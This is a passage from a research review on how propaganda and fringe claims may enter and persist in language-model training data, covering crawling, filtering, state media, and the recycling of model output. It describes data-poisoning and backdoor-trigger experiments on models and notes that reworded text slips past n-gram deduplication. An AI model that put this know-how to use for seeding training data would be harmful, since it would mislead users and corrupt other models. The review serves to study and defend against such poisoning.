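A claim can also change as models pass it on, without any new training. One model summarises an article, a second rewrites the summary for another website, and a third uses that page to answer a question. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) simulated such chains with six models. They started with 20 human-written texts and, in each chain, had one model rewrite a text 50 times in succession. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or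 continue it. Five runs of each combination of model, text and instruction made 1,800 chains.

After every step, software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. Toxicity fell close to zero within a few steps, whatever the starting text. Positivity hardly changed when the models only rephrased the text, but shifted more when they had more freedom. The text got longer with some models and shorter with others.

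The researchers describe these shifts using an attractor, a value towards which texts move from different starting points. They fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one, then calculated the value that scores would approach if the line were applied repeatedly. As with the recycling formula, that value depends on how much of the old value each round keeps. The pull was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a false story that models paraphrase should keep its character longer than one they use as inspiration.

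Testing a single rewrite was a poor way to predict how toxic a model's text would be after many rewrites. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but by the ninth step the Llama model's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

Perez and colleagues did not check whether the claims in the texts were true or whether they survived the rewriting. A racist conspiracy story could lose its insults but keep its accusation, which might make it more acceptable to readers and harder for a toxicity filter to catch. They cite earlier chain experiments with conflicting results. In one, models tended to preserve negative information and threats, as people do, which would favour conspiracy narratives. In another, models showed a strong bias towards factual information, which would make those narratives less likely to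 survive.

Changes may also come suddenly. In a preliminary test with a chain of 50 agents, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the agents passed a story on unaltered for stretches, with bursts of change in between. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that sentences can become more varied through repeated rewriting, and that the model itself stays the same throughout such a chain.

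## Deliberate seeding of training data and the evidence on entrenchment

Entrenchment is a lasting rise in how often successive models state a fringe claim as true. A researcher could look for it by asking each new model the same neutral question with web search switched off. If five successive models stated the claim as true in 2%, 4%, 7%, 10% and 12% of their answers, that would look like entrenchment, particularly if similar claims that nobody had planted stayed at 2%. A series of 2%, 9%, 3%, 2% and 2% would mean that the second model picked up the claim and later models lost it.

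A planted claim becomes entrenched only after five steps. Someone publishes the text, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collects it, and the copy passes the developer's filters. Training on that copy must then change the model's answers. Finally, people must publish enough of those answers for later models to learn the claim from them.

### Getting into the crawl

The Pravda network's output shows that publishing is the easy step in seeding training data. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies about 2 billion web pages roughly once a month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single crawl had included all 40,000, they would have made up about one page in 50,000.

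The site helps crawlers by giving them a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages. Links from other sites may also help, because Common Crawl prioritizes sites that many others link to, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). DFRLab counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

Some propagandists fail at this step. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, built websites that load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so the Glassbridge pages that DFRLab checked in the archive contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same sites used simpler code, and the archive captured their full text.

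Propaganda in a web crawl is hard to count. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024, but also 880,000 for 2020, two years before the network launched. About two thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both countries have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so many of these matches were probably ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the matches as hardcore propaganda. At that rate, the 2024 total would include about 53,000 such documents.

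### What filters remove

Developers train on only part of what crawlers collect, so their choice of pages matters a great deal. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens and typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion, so even the largest of these could hold at most about a fifth of the archive.

Quality filters typically score how well a page is written and do not check whether it is true. Brandizzi found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, and only two per million in the low-quality part. One would expect this gap if most of the matches were newspaper articles, but propaganda written in the style of a newspaper would pass the same filter.

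Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is the natural defence against flooding. A common method compares short sequences of words and discards pages that share too many of them. It works well against a network that copies one article to 150 sites, but much less well against rewording. A 20-word sentence contains 16 sequences of five consecutive words, and replacing every fifth word changes all 16. A language model can reword thousands of articles this way for almost no money.

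Developers may also remove duplicates only within each monthly crawl. FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that anyone can use for training, works this way. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls, so the average article appeared about twice. A page that stays online for years can appear many more times, even though its publisher posted it only once.

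Li and colleagues used an existing database to separate the outlets whose governments control their content from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from applying the 2025 labels to every year, because the database had just reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

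The 93% mainly reflects the loss of competing accounts from independent outlets. All state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the abrupt change in 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. Smaller languages are more exposed, since state media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones, though not all of those outlets were government-controlled.

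Blocking known propaganda sites would miss most of the copies. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection, for long passages shared with Chinese news articles from newspapers that had printed government scripts or from an app that teaches official ideology. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

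Some developers filter by subject as well as by source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers applied extra filters to Russian text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these topics, so what remains online reflects the state's view more than the public's. A filter this broad may also remove the dissent that does exist.

Developers could also try to remove generated text from training data, as *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes. This could weaken the last step of the chain, but it would not remove human-written propaganda, and detectors make many mistakes on short texts.

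### Memorised text and changed answers

DFRLab tested whether a model had absorbed propaganda from the Common Crawl archive. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model without chatbot training, the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times in 2023. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its articles. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have seen them too rarely to memorise them.

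The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so this test cannot show whether models have learned from that network. The test also measures whether a model has memorized a text, not whether it tends to assert the text's claims. A model may be able to complete a hoax from its training data and still answer that the hoax is false when asked.

Waight and colleagues provide better evidence on models' answers. They further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that followed government scripts, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50%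 would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country. This is strong evidence that such text can change a model's answers, but the researchers added the articles at the end of training, and the model's training data contained little other Chinese text. The effect may be smaller if a developer mixes the same articles into trillions of tokens.

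### Poisoning experiments

Data poisoning means planting text in a training collection to change how a model behaves. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a collection of one trillion tokens, that share would be 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, which is roughly what the Pravda network publishes in a day.

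Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models need more planted documents. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The method failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

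DFRLab cites this result as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. That is true of answers to prompts containing the trigger phrase, but changing a model's beliefs about the world is different. The trigger appeared almost only in the planted documents, so adding a billion ordinary pages to the training data gives the model no competing information about what should follow it. It therefore makes sense that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

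A claim about the world usually has to compete with other text on the same subject. If 250 pages claim that a common vaccine is poisonous and a million pages describe it accurately, the false pages make up 0.025% of the training text on the subject. But if 250 pages claim that a town's mayor hid a lead report and only five deny it, the false pages make up 98%. An obscure claim might therefore behave like a trigger, in that a few hundred documents would be enough to plant it in a model of any size. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and doing so would be the most useful extension of their work for understanding propaganda.

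The two also differ in how easy they are to discover. A model with a hidden trigger phrase behaves normally until a user enters it, which ordinary users would never do. A propagandist wants the model to give the false answer to ordinary questions, so anyone who knows the claim can test for it.

Alber and colleagues' experiment is closer to LLM grooming, because it needed no trigger and the false statements competed with accurate medical text. But both teams put their documents directly into the training data, so their results concern only the fourth step and don't measure how many planted pages would get past a crawler and a developer's filters.

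### What later training changes

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a trigger that switched the model from English to German gradually became less reliable. DFRLab is therefore too pessimistic in saying that retraining the whole model is the only fix for harmful content absorbed from web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier results on that question as inconclusive.

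Chatbot training has clearly changed how models handle conspiracy theories. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) examined how readily GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without such training, produced conspiracy theories it had memorised. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that, among models without chatbot training, larger ones were more likely than smaller ones to affirm a conspiracy theory when given a related prompt. By contrast, GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when Costello and colleagues told it to promote them. Successive chatbots can therefore respond better to questions about a famous conspiracy theory even as their underlying models absorb more text about it.

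A general slant seems harder to remove than a specific claim. Waight and colleagues asked commercial chatbots the same political questions in Chinese and English, then had nine people compare translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the original language of each. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time on questions about China and about half the time on other questions. When a language model judged the answers, the figure for questions about China was 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus, so neither size nor chatbot training had removed the difference.

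The training data of these commercial models are secret, and Chinese web text might favour China even without government scripts. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the six studies together. The last study compared answers about 37 countries in each country's main language and in English. The local-language answers tended to favour the government more in countries with less press freedom.

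### How much of the web models now write

The final step requires models' answers to return to the web in large enough numbers. Measurements of AI-generated text on the web put an upper limit on how much of this material there is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, give or take about one percentage point, contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages collected since 2019 and excludes pages with very little text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

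Detector errors make a large correction necessary. If f is the fraction of pages that a detector flags, e its false positive rate and c the fraction of generated pages it catches, the true share is

p = (f − e)/(c − e)

The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In outside tests, it caught about 72% of fully generated English texts but 36% of those in other languages. The researchers used a more detailed version of this formula, with separate error rates for different kinds of pages. Their estimates for August 2026 were 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The second estimate is much less certain because the detector missed most non-English generated text.

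Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and flagged only 10%. It had flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of generated pages, the formula gives a true share of 12.7%. For the true share to be about 30%, the detector must have caught only three in ten generated pages. The study's stricter threshold and the menus and other standard text left on the pages may explain part of the gap. Nobody has reconciled the two results, so a cautious estimate of the English share is between a tenth and a third.

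According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, the open detector and a commercial version gave the same result on 96% of the pages both examined. Most of that agreement comes from pages that neither detector flagged. If the two flagged equally many pages, the published agreement statistics imply that more than a third of the pages one flagged were not flagged by the other.

Newer web pages contain more generated text than older ones. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that a commercial detector classified about 35% of newly published English websites as generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. It classified almost none of the sites published before ChatGPT that way, so false positives probably explain little of the figure. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10%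 to 15% of pages carry a date.

Under the recycling formula, a claim's share would settle at about 1.5 times its share of human-written pages if 24% of the text were generated and the claim appeared twice as often in the model's output as in its training data. The share would keep growing only if the claim appeared more than four times as often. Developers who favour sites that many others link to would take in less generated text, since generated text made up 12% of the most linked-to sites and 27.5% of the least.

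Most of this text has nothing to do with conspiracy theories, and some of it only passed through a model for editing. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relation between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and its rate of factual errors. But with 33 monthly samples, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so they could have missed a modest one. A change in how often one fringe claim appears would be too small to show up in the average error rate. The evidence is weakest on how often published AI text states a fringe claim that its users did not ask for, which nobody has measured.

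### Tests over successive models

No published study appears to have followed a fringe or conspiracy claim through successive generations of models and measured how often the models state it as true. Experiments on model collapse track words, errors and variety, while audits of chatbots mostly test what a search brings up that day. Waight and colleagues repeated some of their tests on current models and found that they completed phrases from Chinese state media much more often than older models did, but newer models may simply memorize more text of every kind. Dolezal and colleagues list the effect of repeated training on factual accuracy as a question for future research.

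A good experiment would use harmless claims about invented places, so that no real page could support or contradict them. Researchers could write 200 claims, plant each one in anywhere from one to 1,000 documents, and add rebuttals for half of the claims. They would train a model from scratch on these documents and a large body of human text, with normal filtering and chatbot training. The model's answers to a realistic mix of requests would then make up a quarter of the next model's training data, while the older text stayed in the collection.

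The researchers would train a second series of models the same way, but delete every statement of the planted claims from the output before reusing it. Any difference between the two series would come from recycling the claims. After three generations, the researchers would remove the original planted documents from both. If the claims disappeared from the second series but persisted or became more common in the first, recycled model output would be sustaining them without the planted documents.

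Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 independent answers from each model. Twelve questions about each of the 200 claims would produce 2,400 answers, but answers about the same claim tend to be similar, so adding claims would help more than adding questions. The researchers would also have to run each series several times, because a rare claim can disappear or become more common by chance.

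Small models trained on invented facts may not behave like commercial ones, so the experiment would need a companion study of real models. Several developers publish both their models and their training data. Researchers could ask a series of these models, with search switched off, about claims that propagandists are known to have planted and about similar claims that they did not plant. The training data would show how many pages made each claim and whether that number had grown. Testing each model before and after its chatbot training would show which claims it had learned and which of those it had then been trained not to repeat.
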